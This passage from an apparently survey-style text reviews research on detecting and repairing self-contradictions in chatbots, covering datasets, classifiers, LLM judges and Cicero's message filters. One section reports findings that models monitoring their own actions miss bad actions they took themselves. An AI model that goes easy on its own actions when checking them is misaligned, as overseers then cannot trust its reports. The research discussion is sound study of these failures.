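The whole-dialogue method did better on conversations like those in its training data and much worse elsewhere. The last row suggests why. Nie and colleagues deleted the turns that the last utterance contradicted from the contradictory conversations, so the correct answer became "no contradiction". The whole-dialogue method still flagged about two thirds of them. It had evidently learned to recognize how crowdworkers write deliberate contradictions, rather than relying on a comparison with earlier turns. The structured method made the same mistake only about a fifth of the time.

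The training data also affected accuracy. When Nie and colleagues trained the structured method on Dialogue NLI instead of DECODE, its accuracy on the chatbot conversations was 75.3 per cent.

The structured method's 84.7 per cent probably overstates its performance somewhat. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting*, found that about a third of the test conversations without a contradiction contained just one utterance from the person and one from the chatbot. In these conversations, the structured method has no earlier chatbot utterance to compare with the latest one, so it presumably got them right by default.

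Contradictions also made up half of that test set, far more than in ordinary use. In the raw conversations it came from, only 381 of 8,933 utterances were contradictory. On those conversations, the structured method had a recall of 74 per cent and a precision of 24 per cent, so it caught about 283 contradictions and raised about 900 false alarms. Nie and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could still use it for strict blocking. That makes sense in casual chat, where the chatbot can replace a blocked remark with a different one, but not when an assistant has to report a particular fact.

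Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely as a conversation grows. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag an utterance that follows twenty others 18 per cent of the time. Some of the earlier utterances may also no longer hold. After the assistant says "I misread Tom's calendar", the structured method still pairs every new utterance with the statement the assistant withdrew. Comparing a draft only with the current entries of a commitment store would avoid this and usually leave fewer pairs to check.

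### Who scored the chosen replies

Nie and colleagues also used the structured method to rerank drafts from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They produced the drafts either with beam search, which looks for the most probable wordings, or with sampling, which picks words partly at random. BlenderBot had contradicted itself at half of the conversation points they used, so the contradiction rates before reranking are high.

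| Contradictory replies (per cent) | Before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, scored by the classifier | 38.1 | 22.7 |
| Beam search, judged by people | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Sampling, scored by the classifier | 29.0 | 1.1 |
| Sampling, judged by people | 31.8 | 25.6 |

With sampling, reranking removed nearly all the contradictions according to the classifier, but about a fifth according to human judges. The classifier was scoring replies that it had chosen itself, so its figure of 1.1 per cent means only that BlenderBot nearly always produced some draft that the classifier accepted, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. With beam search, the drafts were often slight rephrasings of each other, so when the classifier flagged one, it tended to flag the rest.

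The classifier's ordinary errors don't fully explain the gap. On the raw conversations, its recall was r = 0.743 and its false alarm rate was f = 0.105. With those rates and a share of bad drafts p = 0.318, the earlier formula for blocking with resampling predicts that about 12 per cent of the replies would still be contradictory, but people found that 25.6 per cent were.

The formula assumes that each new draft is as likely to be bad as any other. Where BlenderBot has already gone wrong, many of its drafts may repeat the mistake. Reranking also picks the draft with the lowest contradiction score, and a contradiction that the classifier doesn't recognise can score very low.

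The classifier was a decent measure of contradiction when it hadn't chosen the replies. Across chatbots, its average score correlated at 0.81 with the share of utterances that people marked as contradictory. A designer can therefore use one classifier to choose replies, but should evaluate them with people or at least with a different classifier.

*BotsTalk* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) generated 300,000 conversations between chatbots as training data, using an NLI classifier to filter the drafts, but did not evaluate the filter. Some of the chatbots specialised in talking about themselves, others in knowledge or empathy, and each saw only the background text for its own speciality. A moderator with access to all the background text ran the classifier on every draft, and the chatbot redrafted until one passed. For example, the moderator should reject a remark about torn sandals from a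 speaker whose persona includes "I wear sneakers everyday".

The classifier labelled about half of the utterances contradictory. About 70 per cent of these conflicted with text that the chatbot hadn't seen, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbots were inconsistent. But they don't report the classifier's precision on these drafts, and false alarms could account for many of the rejections. They trained it on general sentence pairs because they considered Dialogue NLI biased towards persona conversations. In tests by Nie and colleagues, a structured classifier trained on general pairs correctly classified only 73 per cent of the balanced chatbot conversations.

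People judged the finished conversations more engaging than ones written by crowdworkers, by 57 to 43 per cent, and more interesting and more human by smaller margins. Nobody rated consistency, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the moderator improved it.

### Pairs that leave out the question

Suppose a chatbot says "I love to eat rice!", the user later asks "Don't you like noodles?", and the chatbot answers "I dislike!" The structured method would receive only the chatbot's two utterances, which look contradictory without the user's question. The example comes from CDConv, a Chinese dataset that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built partly to address this problem.

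Jin and colleagues tried rewriting each utterance before classification so that it would make sense on its own. In their example, a person asks for the chatbot's favourite singer, and its reply, "Mine is johnny cash of course," becomes "My favorite singer is Johnny Cash, of course." The chatbot then says that it never got to see Johnny Cash play. When the person wishes they could go to one of his concerts, the chatbot answers, "I have not been since last year though." The contradiction with its earlier remark becomes apparent only after the rewriting model restores the missing words "to Johnny Cash's concert". Annotators restored any missing words in 40,000 utterances to train that model.

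Jin and colleagues relabelled the DECODE chatbot conversations, producing 1,889 examples, 453 of them contradictory. They also made a balanced set of 906. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds, and joint accuracy, which requires both the verdict and the contradicted utterances to be right. Rewriting raised AUPR from 75.4% to 81.9% and joint accuracy from 69.9% to 74.4%.

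Jin and colleagues measured the AUPR gain on the full test set and the joint accuracy gain on the balanced one. Both gains required averaging the results of three rewriting models. With a single rewriting model, AUPR rose by 3.2 points and joint accuracy by 3.7 on the same sets. The labels came from people, but the experiment tested only detection. It did not include reranking or blocking replies, so how much rewriting would improve a chatbot's actual replies is unknown.

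Adding the person's preceding turn to each utterance made detection worse, lowering AUPR from 75.4 to 71.6. The classifier apparently needed the missing words put in the right place. Rewriting models trained on other datasets didn't help much either, and one cut AUPR to 52.8.

Incomplete wording also explains only some of the missed contradictions. Jin and colleagues examined 95 misses and found that the last utterance was incomplete in 28. When they rewrote those 28 utterances by hand, the classifier caught 18 of the contradictions, fewer than one in five of all the misses. When their model did the rewriting, the classifier caught 15.

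Zheng and colleagues studied a wider set of contradictions in 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. They found roughly one contradiction per conversation of about 30 turns. In 54 per cent of these, the chatbot contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Another 16 per cent were within a single reply, so a method that compares a reply only with earlier ones can't catch them. For example, a chatbot answered a question about children with "No, I only have a daughter."

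In 18 per cent of the contradictions, the chatbot confused its role with the user's. In one conversation, it told the user that it was starting its third year of junior high school and asked, "and you?" The user replied only "Emm", and the chatbot then said that it was older and in senior high school, as if it were the user. Most of the remaining contradictions involved facts about the world or the time of the chat, which CDConv leaves out.

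To collect enough examples, Zheng and colleagues asked the chatbots questions likely to produce contradictions. The most effective were about something the user had just said. For instance, after a user remarked that chrysanthemums bloom beautifully in autumn, the next question was whether the chatbot knew which season they bloom in. EVA contradicted the conversation in 62 per cent of its replies to such questions, and PLATO in 43 per cent. The finished dataset has 11,660 two-turn conversations, 4,351 of which contain a contradiction.

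A RoBERTa classifier that saw only the chatbot's two utterances was right 75.7 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent when it saw the whole conversation. The best method reached 80.4 per cent by running three classifiers in sequence, one for each type of contradiction, and giving each only the context it needed. Its F1 score was 71 for contradictions of the earlier conversation, but it did poorly on the rarer types, scoring 48 for confused roles and 33 for contradictions within a reply. These scores measure agreement with human labels, and no chatbot used the classifiers to choose its replies.

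CDConv doesn't necessarily overturn the finding that pairs work better than whole dialogues. Its test conversations came from the same chatbots and questions as its training conversations, and the whole-dialogue method also did better on DECODE when the training and test data were alike. Zheng and colleagues show that context contains useful information, but Nie and colleagues show that a classifier given all of it may learn something other than how to detect contradictions. Rewriting is a sensible compromise because it adds the missing context while the classifier still compares only two sentences.

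Some errors had nothing to do with context. In one, a chatbot said it worked two or three hours a day and then gave its hours as 8.30 am to 6.30 pm. Both utterances were clear, but the classifier missed the contradiction because finding it takes arithmetic.

### Contradictions that no pair contains

Even a perfect classifier of pairs will miss some contradictions. Consider three statements by the same speaker:

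1. "All my siblings are older than me."
2. "Ann is my sister."
3. "Ann is younger than me."

The first two statements can both be true if Ann is an older sister, the first and third if she isn't a sibling, and the last two if she is a younger sister. But all three can't be true together. When the speaker makes the third statement, the structured method compares it with each of the other two, finds both pairs compatible and passes it. Welleck and colleagues excluded such cases from Dialogue NLI by assuming that every contradiction is between two sentences.

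Checking three statements at a time would catch this case but miss some others. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that for any N of at least 3, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 facts in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. A scheduling example shows how the proof works. Suppose Dana has five meetings and only four free days, and her assistant tells her that the two meetings in each of the ten possible pairs are on different days. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all ten would require five free days.

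If the assistant leaves out any one of the ten statements, the other nine are consistent, because the two meetings in the omitted statement can share a day. A critic would therefore find the contradiction only by checking all ten together. Checking every combination isn't practical, however. A new statement after twenty earlier ones requires twenty comparisons in pairs, but the earlier statements form more than a million combinations to compare it with.

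A critic can instead examine the whole commitment store at once. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) defines this task and proposes a model for it. The paper calls a set of statements inconsistent if any two or more of them are logically inconsistent together. For a structured subject such as a timetable, the assistant could also give the proposed days and constraints to an ordinary scheduling program. It is unclear how often such contradictions occur in conversation, but they are probably more common in planning, where several constraints apply to the same few days, than in small talk.

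### What later work replaced

In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) gathered contradictions that dialogue models had produced themselves, rather than ones that crowdworkers wrote on purpose. They report that training on these substantially improves methods for suppressing contradictions. Their collection addresses the weakness that the deleted turns exposed in DECODE, since a critic has to catch a model's accidental contradictions, which may not sound like a person's deliberate ones.

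Researchers have also used Dialogue NLI and DECODE for purposes other than filtering. According to *MoCoRP* (2025), research with such datasets has focused on making agents keep to a persona, for example by giving the model that writes the replies a memory trained on NLI pairs. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) used an NLI classifier's output as a training signal. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) uses language models to detect and revise contradictory utterances.

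Large language models have also replaced the classifier. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) has eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-405B, label statements as entailed, contradicted or unknown, and checks their answers to several queries for contradictions. In the story benchmark that keeps a ledger of facts, a language model compares each reply with the whole ledger. Such a critic can interpret a question about noodles or add up working hours without a separate rewriting model or a classifier for each type of contradiction.

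But the whole-dialogue method also read everything at once, and its high accuracy on familiar data hid how little it relied on the earlier turns. Designers can check a newer critic for the same fault by deleting the statement that a flagged message contradicts and running the critic again. If it still flags the message, something other than the contradiction is triggering the flag.

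## Language models that explain a contradiction and repair it

A contradiction score is enough to block a draft or rank it below others, but a model that has to rewrite the draft also needs an explanation of what is wrong. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) used two language models, an analyzer and an editor. The analyzer reads a whole dialogue, decides whether a speaker contradicts themselves, and writes a short explanation of which utterances conflict and why. The editor uses the dialogue and the explanation to rewrite either the later conflicting utterance or both.

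Wen and colleagues collected 12,387 dialogues, 6,130 of them contradictory. ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, which average four sentences, from keywords on everyday topics such as food and films. It also wrote the reference explanations. The consistent dialogues came from two existing datasets, DailyDialog and Wizard of Wikipedia. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned several small open-weight models on most of the dialogues and tested them on the remaining 2,728.

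| Model | Detection accuracy before fine-tuning (per cent) | After | Valid explanations before (per cent) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 97.4 | 10.6 | 86.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.1 | 96.7 | 16.4 | 83.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 33.6 | 95.2 | 32.5 | 87.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 49.9 | 96.9 | 23.6 | 79.5 |

The figures before fine-tuning partly reflect how the models phrased their answers. Wen and colleagues identified the verdicts by searching for phrases such as "no contradiction", and 388 of Vicuna's answers contained none of them. They counted an explanation as valid if it was similar enough to ChatGPT's, which favours models trained on ChatGPT's wording. But human graders also preferred the fine-tuned models' explanations, and the average completeness score they gave Mistral rose from 1.02 to 1.78 out of 2 after fine-tuning.

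Before fine-tuning, Mistral was much better at detecting contradictions than at explaining them. In one dialogue, one speaker was enthusiastic about a physics experiment and the other disliked it, and Mistral treated this difference as a contradiction. An editor that relied on this explanation would have tried to make the two speakers agree.

### What the detector may have learned

Since every contradictory dialogue came from ChatGPT and every consistent one from elsewhere, a detector could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style without comparing any utterances. Wen and colleagues mixed the topics and chose consistent dialogues of similar length, but they didn't test whether the models had learned to recognise the source. They could have tested this by asking ChatGPT for consistent dialogues on the same keywords, or by deleting the contradicted utterances, a test that revealed a weakness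 in the whole-dialogue method on DECODE.

The fine-tuned Mistral's recall and F1 score imply that it wrongly flagged at most about 25 of the 1,437 consistent dialogues. Those dialogues may have been easy to recognise by their source, or they may just have been easy to judge. Two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, reached only 67 and 68 per cent accuracy. If they were trained on the same dialogues, this would suggest that the source was hard to recognise, but Wen and colleagues don't say whether they were.

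The repair results are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that the fine-tuned Mistral was only detecting machine-written text. It flagged 49 per cent of the dialogues before the editors revised them and between 4 and 10 per cent afterwards. Language models still wrote the revised dialogues, so a detector of machine-written text should have kept flagging them.

A detector could produce both results by learning a narrower cue, warm agreement in the final utterance. It would then stop flagging a dialogue once an editor had changed that utterance. In the contradictory examples that the paper prints, one speaker rejects something, the other praises it, and the first then joins in the praise, on subjects including tofu, heavy metal, scuba diving and spicy food. Some of these examples are hardly contradictions, since a speaker who finds heavy metal too noisy can still agree that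 it has energy and passion.

### Editing one utterance or both

Explaining the contradiction to the editor helped a little. With a fine-tuned Mistral as editor, the detector flagged 4.3 per cent of the revised dialogues when the editor had an explanation and 6.9 per cent when it did not. For the other three editors tested both ways, the explanation lowered the figure by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. But all these figures come from the same fine-tuned Mistral detector. Reranking with the DECODE classifier removed far more contradictions when the classifier counted them than when people did, and the repair results could be inflated in the same way.

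The two kinds of edit also differ in whether they change the speaker's earlier statement. In the dialogue about physics, a speaker says "No, I don't like science experiments" and later calls their practical applications fascinating. Editing only the later utterance makes the speaker say they would rather focus on practical uses. Editing both changes the first answer to "Yeah, I found it fascinating", which removes the conflict by reversing the speaker's opinion.

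Editing both utterances is useful for cleaning up stored dialogues, for example before training on them. In a live conversation, the user has already read the earlier utterance, so a critic that checks each message before Dana's assistant sends it can edit only the new message, even if the mistake is in the earlier one.

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines a task that suggests another kind of repair. A model receives a premise P and a hypothesis H that a judge considers contradictory, and must write an explanation E such that P and E together entail H. If P is that Tom is free all afternoon and H is that he has a meeting until four, E could be that he has just accepted a new meeting, so that both statements can be true.

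For a working assistant, E also has to be true, which an entailment test doesn't check. If the assistant had misread the calendar, the story about a new meeting would make the conversation consistent, but it would be a false excuse. An editor should therefore check when each calendar entry was made before choosing whether to explain a change or retract a mistake.

### Newer models as judges

Newer models can detect contradictions without fine-tuning. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as judges on 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues from Sato and colleagues' collection, which contains contradictions that dialogue models made by accident. The judges were not trained on these dialogues for the test, so they could not learn the kind of shortcut that Wen and colleagues' data allowed.

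Lewis and colleagues compared a plain prompt with their method, VISTA, which splits each turn into separate claims and checks them against a store of earlier claims. With VISTA alone, GPT-5 had an F1 score of only 24.9, because claims taken out of a conversation can look compatible when they aren't. For example, "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city" could describe two different brothers. Also giving the model the dialogue history raised its score to 86.1.

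| Model | Precision, plain prompt | Recall, plain prompt | F1, plain prompt | F1, claims with history and store | F1, claims with history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 63.6 | 74.5 | 82.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 | 74.8 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 72.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9 | 94.4 | 67.0 | 42.7 | 19.1 |

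The last two columns show how much the store of earlier claims contributed. Removing it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by almost 23 points and GPT-5's by only one. A strong model can apparently find the relevant earlier statement in the transcript, at least in dialogues like these. Llama-3.1-8B's respectable score with the plain prompt is misleading, because the model labeled about 455 of the 500 dialogues contradictory.

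Half of the test dialogues were contradictory, which again inflates precision. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 20 of the 250 consistent dialogues. If it kept the same error rates on the raw chatbot conversations behind DECODE, a third of its flags would be correct, compared with about a quarter for the old pairwise classifier. Newer models may do better.

*RankJudge* tests 21 judges, including newer models, on a harder task. Each judge reads two conversations about the same document, one of which contains a planted flaw. There are seven types of flaw, including self-contradiction, evasion and unnecessary refusal. The judge gets credit only if it names the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 1,959 and the worst, gpt-oss-20b, scored 762. The ratings combine all seven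 types, so they don't show how well any model detects contradictions alone.

The judge has to name the flaw, which matters for repair because a wrong diagnosis leads the editor to fix the wrong problem. Weak judges tended to overuse the label "evasion". The weakest judge's share of evasion labels was 41.6 percentage points above the correct share, while Gemini's share of each label was within 2 points of the correct one. Better instructions may not make a poor judge accurate. Four revised prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 failed to raise its accuracy to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the benchmark's designers recommend changing the judge instead.

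In a long conversation, a critic must also find the right earlier statement among many. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) stores earlier claims in a graph, which resembles a commitment store and links subjects to what a speaker has said about them. A language model extracts the claims, and fixed rules then look for negations, opposites, changed numbers and incompatible values. Shil and Samui report that this method finds more of the long-range inconsistencies than existing evaluators do, especially in extended conversations. It could still miss a conflict if the language model extracts the wrong claim.

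### Honest changes of mind

A judge with good recall can still raise false alarms if it treats every change of position as a contradiction. Wen and colleagues count "changes in attitude" as contradictions, so a detector trained on their data learns to flag the agent when a user persuades it. Lewis and colleagues store opinions as well as facts so that they can catch later reversals, but their procedure has no step for removing a withdrawn claim.

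Shil and Samui use labels to avoid some false alarms. Their extractor marks each claim as exclusive, if only one value can hold, or additive, if several can. A meeting's topic would be additive, for example, because a meeting can be about both the budget and hiring. The extractor also distinguishes statements from advice and hypotheticals, and the rules compare only claims of the same kind. Another filter is meant to avoid flagging legitimate revisions.

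RankJudge also allows for honest revision. In the good conversation of a self-contradiction pair, the assistant is supposed to keep its qualifiers consistent and say openly when it changes position. A judge that mistook such a change for a contradiction could pick the wrong conversation. But the benchmark's overall ratings don't distinguish this mistake from others, and VISTA's test has no separate category for honest revisions, so it is still unclear how often current judges flag a legitimate change of mind as a contradiction. A direct test would add an open retraction to each contradictory dialogue and measure how many flags disappear.

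### Models that judge their own drafts

The cheapest critic is the model that wrote the draft. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat their own errors differently by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In the simplest case, the error is that 1 + 1 makes 3. The blind spot is

1 − aₘ/aᵤ,

where aₘ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in its own turn, and aᵤ is the share when the error is the user's. If a model recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 28 per cent of its own, its blind spot is 65 per cent. The average over 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4.

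The models could often correct these errors but didn't do so unprompted. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Tsui attributes the failure to training data that contain almost no examples of a speaker correcting themselves. Fine-tuning on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

However, tests with planted errors exaggerate how much a fresh look can achieve. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest. The test also differs from a critic's work because the model went on writing without being asked to check its own answer.

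In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models assess the correctness or risk of actions in four coding and tool-use datasets. Models more often failed to report a bad action when it appeared in their own previous turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model that the action was its own did not by itself cause the bias. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on fixed examples, which the model being tested didn't write, can make a model that monitors its own actions look more reliable than it is in use.

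RankJudge only appears to show the opposite, because its judges read finished conversations from outside, and the flaws were ones that the writing model had planted on instruction. GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges on conversations it had written and seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus rose from eleventh to third on its own conversations. A model can recognise a familiar kind of flaw more easily than it can notice one it doesn't know it has made.

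A designer can remove the bias that Khullar and colleagues found by pasting the draft and the earlier messages into a new conversation as quoted text, but this gives the model no new knowledge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, gave models a problem and a finished answer to judge, and having a model check its own answers still helped least. The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

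Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, how much the share of correct answers would rise if a model kept drafting until the checker accepted one. For the imaginary critic of the scheduling assistant, the gain would be 20 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or another model in their family.

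This may be partly because newer models already check themselves while writing, so a second check by the same model finds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

None of these experiments involved contradictions in conversation, where a consistency critic has an advantage over a checker of mathematics because it can read the earlier statement. But the results favour using a critic from a different model family and giving it access to facts that the writer didn't use. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) checked every action of its planning agents against a formal model of the task. Adding a critic didn't improve on a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The paper also cites earlier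 work in which self-critique made plans worse and a sound external verifier made them better. For Dana's assistant, a program that reads the calendar would be such a verifier.

### A counselling system that revises its questions

*PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is a Korean-language counselling system built around a loop of drafting, critique and revision. It is for the early part of counselling, when the counsellor is still finding out what troubles the client. The system records the client's difficulties under six headings, such as what triggered them and how they affect daily life. It then scores the gaps in this record and prepares questions to fill the largest.

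Suppose a client writes that they have slept badly since changing jobs. The system plans the kind of reply to give, perhaps a reflection followed by an open question, and a language model drafts two or three sentences. The critic then checks whether the draft needs a question, whether it fits the client's last message and the conversation so far, and whether it repeats a recent reply. The critic can keep, remove, or replace the question, or add one if the draft has none. If the draft asks again when the trouble began, the critic can ask for a replacement and give its reason. Another component, the refiner, then takes a new question from the prepared list, perhaps about how the client copes at work.

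As in Wen and colleagues' system, the critic passes a verdict and a reason to an editor. Limiting the edit to one of four operations on one part of the reply leaves the editor little room to introduce new errors. But the critic doesn't look for contradictions. If PsyProbe told the client that poor sleep is normal after a job change and then drafted a reply calling it worrying, none of the instructions would specifically require the critic to object.

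Park and colleagues had 27 people talk to a certified human counsellor, a plain GPT-4o counsellor and PsyProbe for up to 20 minutes each. PsyProbe asked a question in 81.5 per cent of its replies, compared with 83 per cent for the human and 26.3 per cent for GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants rated their willingness to continue the conversation at 1.19 with PsyProbe, 0.33 with GPT-4o and 1.59 with the human.

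These comparisons test the whole system rather than the critic alone. Park and colleagues also removed parts of PsyProbe and measured how closely its replies resembled the human counsellor's, but they removed the critic and the component that prepares the questions only as a pair. Removing both lowered the similarity score from 0.554 to 0.547 with GPT-4o and from 0.538 to 0.521 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prepared questions alone could explain these small drops and the high rate of questions. To measure the critic's own contribution, they would have had to keep the prepared questions, send the drafts unrevised, and have people compare them with the revised replies.

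## The message filters of the Diplomacy agent Cicero

Meta tested the critics in Cicero, its agent for the board game Diplomacy, one at a time. Seven players each control a power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. An army or fleet can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's. If two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so players rarely make progress without help. Players can promise each other this help, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

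Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, against people who didn't know that they were playing an AI. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that it sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. (The scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so the average for all seven players is 14.3.)

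### A plan for every message

Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 12.9 million messages in human games. Before the model writes a message, a planning program chooses an intent, which is a set of moves for Cicero and the player it will address. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero plays Austria, and the intent is for its army in Vienna to move to Bohemia with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia. The model then drafts a message to Italy that proposes working together and says, "If you support me into BOH I think we'd both be able to grow".

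The planner predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then picks a move for Cicero that does well against those predictions. For the recipient of a message, it picks the move that helps Cicero most from those that the recipient is likely to make and that a person might plausibly suggest. It repeats this whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays its most recently planned move at the end of the turn. A message can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it but not the moves that follow, so a match with the plan doesn't show that Cicero kept its word.

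The human messages in the training data came without intents, so Meta had to reconstruct them. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a second model that read each conversation up to a given message and predicted the moves that would follow. The developers added an invented exchange in which both players say they have entered their orders, so that the prediction would reflect the latest proposal. In a test on 194 messages, the predicted moves included those people had found in the message 97 per cent of the time.

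Giving the model an intent prevented some errors before any critic checked its drafts. Two expert players rated drafts in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 83 per cent of the drafts consistent with Cicero's plan when the model was given only the conversation and the board, and 93 per cent when it was also given the intent. Consistency with the board rose from 84 to 87 per cent. The experts were co-authors of the paper and had chosen the situations because they were interesting, so the figures may not be typical.

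Meta's *CICERO* (2022) explains that the agent writes several candidate messages, then filters them to reduce nonsense, keep them consistent with its intent and improve its prospects in the game.

### Sixteen classifiers trained on spoiled messages

The first filter uses 16 classifiers to detect nonsense, including contradictions, impossible moves and references to events that never happened. Too few people could label real mistakes to provide enough training data, so the developers automatically corrupted human messages and trained each classifier to tell the originals from the corrupted versions.

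| How the developers produced the bad examples | Classifiers | Share of drafts each flagged in live games (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped a place or a power for another | 3 | 0.8 to 5.5 |
| Hid half the words and had a model guess them | 8 | 9.5 to 19.7 |
| Did the same with messages containing numbers | 1 | 4.8 |
| Did the same with messages containing negations | 1 | 7.6 |
| Had a model write a message without seeing the board | 1 | 18.1 |
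| Had such a model complete a reason, for example after "because" | 1 | 18.8 |
| Removed one to three earlier messages, so that the reply no longer followed | 1 | 1.2 |

The models that guessed words or wrote messages were deliberately weak. A model that can't see the board can write a fluent request for support from an army that doesn't exist, and Cicero's own model made the same kind of mistake. The separate classifiers for numbers and reasons target known weaknesses. For instance, Cicero's model often miscounted armies by one or two.

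In the message about Bohemia, swapping BOH for BUD would make Austria ask for support into Budapest, which it already owns at the start of the game. A classifier trained on swapped places should flag that version and pass the original. The labels take almost no work to produce, but they are noisy. A swap doesn't always make a message wrong, since an army may be able to move to either of two regions, and some of the original human messages contain mistakes or lies.

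A draft fails if any one of the 16 classifiers gives it a probability of nonsense above that classifier's threshold. Each additional classifier adds another chance of a false alarm, as each additional pair does when taking the highest score over many pairs of utterances. But the classifiers overlapped considerably. Together they blocked 53 per cent of drafts in live games, compared with the roughly 86 per cent they would have blocked if they had flagged drafts independently at the rates in the table.

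### How much nonsense got through

To choose the thresholds, Brown and colleagues had experts label messages from 11 games that an earlier version of the agent had played against people. The tuning set contained 1,448 messages, of which 348 were nonsense. With the final thresholds, the classifiers had a recall of 90.2 per cent and a flag rate of 63.19 per cent.

| | Nonsense | Sensible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
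| Blocked | 314 | 601 | 915 |
| Passed | 34 | 499 | 533 |
| Total | 348 | 1,100 | 1,448 |

Of the 915 messages the classifiers blocked, 314 were nonsense, a precision of 34 per cent. The other 601 were sensible, and made up more than half of all the sensible messages. Filtering reduced the share of nonsense from 24 per cent of the drafts to 6.4 per cent of the messages that passed, and Cicero had to write 2.72 drafts on average for each one that passed.

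Blocking so many sensible messages was a reasonable choice for this game. The planner and language model took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message, several computers worked in parallel, and a new draft could express the same intent in different words. A nonsensical message could lose Cicero an ally. It could also lead to more nonsense, because the language model tends to imitate earlier messages in the conversation.

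The 6.4 per cent figure is optimistic because Brown and colleagues set the thresholds on the same messages. They tried many random combinations of thresholds, and some will suit a particular set of 348 mistakes by luck. Bakhtin and colleagues report a recall of 83 per cent on a separate evaluation set of 362 messages, 96 of them nonsense. This means the filters caught about 80 of the 96, and with so few examples the true recall could plausibly be from 75 to 90 per cent. They don't give a flag rate for this set. If it was the same as before, about 12 per cent of the messages that passed were still nonsense, almost twice the share in the tuning set.

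Even the evaluation set wasn't entirely new, because its messages came from the same 11 games. Brown and colleagues also labelled 1,457 messages from ten later games, of which 214 (15 per cent) were nonsense. They report recall on this third set in a graph rather than as a single number. They say they weighed recall on the test set against the flag rate when choosing the thresholds, so the third set may have influenced the choice too.

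The classifiers blocked 53 per cent of drafts in the league games, compared with 63 per cent in the tuning set. This could mean that the final agent wrote less nonsense, that the classifiers missed more of it, or both. Nobody reports labelling the league messages, so we can't tell which from the flag rate. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, so if 6 per cent were nonsense, its six opponents would have received about eight nonsensical messages between them in each game.

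### The advantage of saying "ok"

A critic that blocks messages containing mistakes can favour messages that say very little, because a detailed plan for three armies has many more places to go wrong than a reply like "Ok". Training classifiers on messages with swapped names can add to this bias. Only a message that mentions a place or a power can have a name swapped, so every spoiled example in this training data contains such a mention. A classifier could learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of a mistake.

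Brown and colleagues looked for this bias by measuring how long the passed messages were and how many mentioned game terms or numbers. The classifiers trained on swapped names reduced the share of messages with such mentions. Those trained on guessed words or on the weak model's messages did not, although three of them tended to pass shorter messages. They also tested a simpler filter that blocks a message if the language model assigns too low a probability to any of its words. This filter lowered both measures, presumably because specific details are harder to predict than pleasantries.

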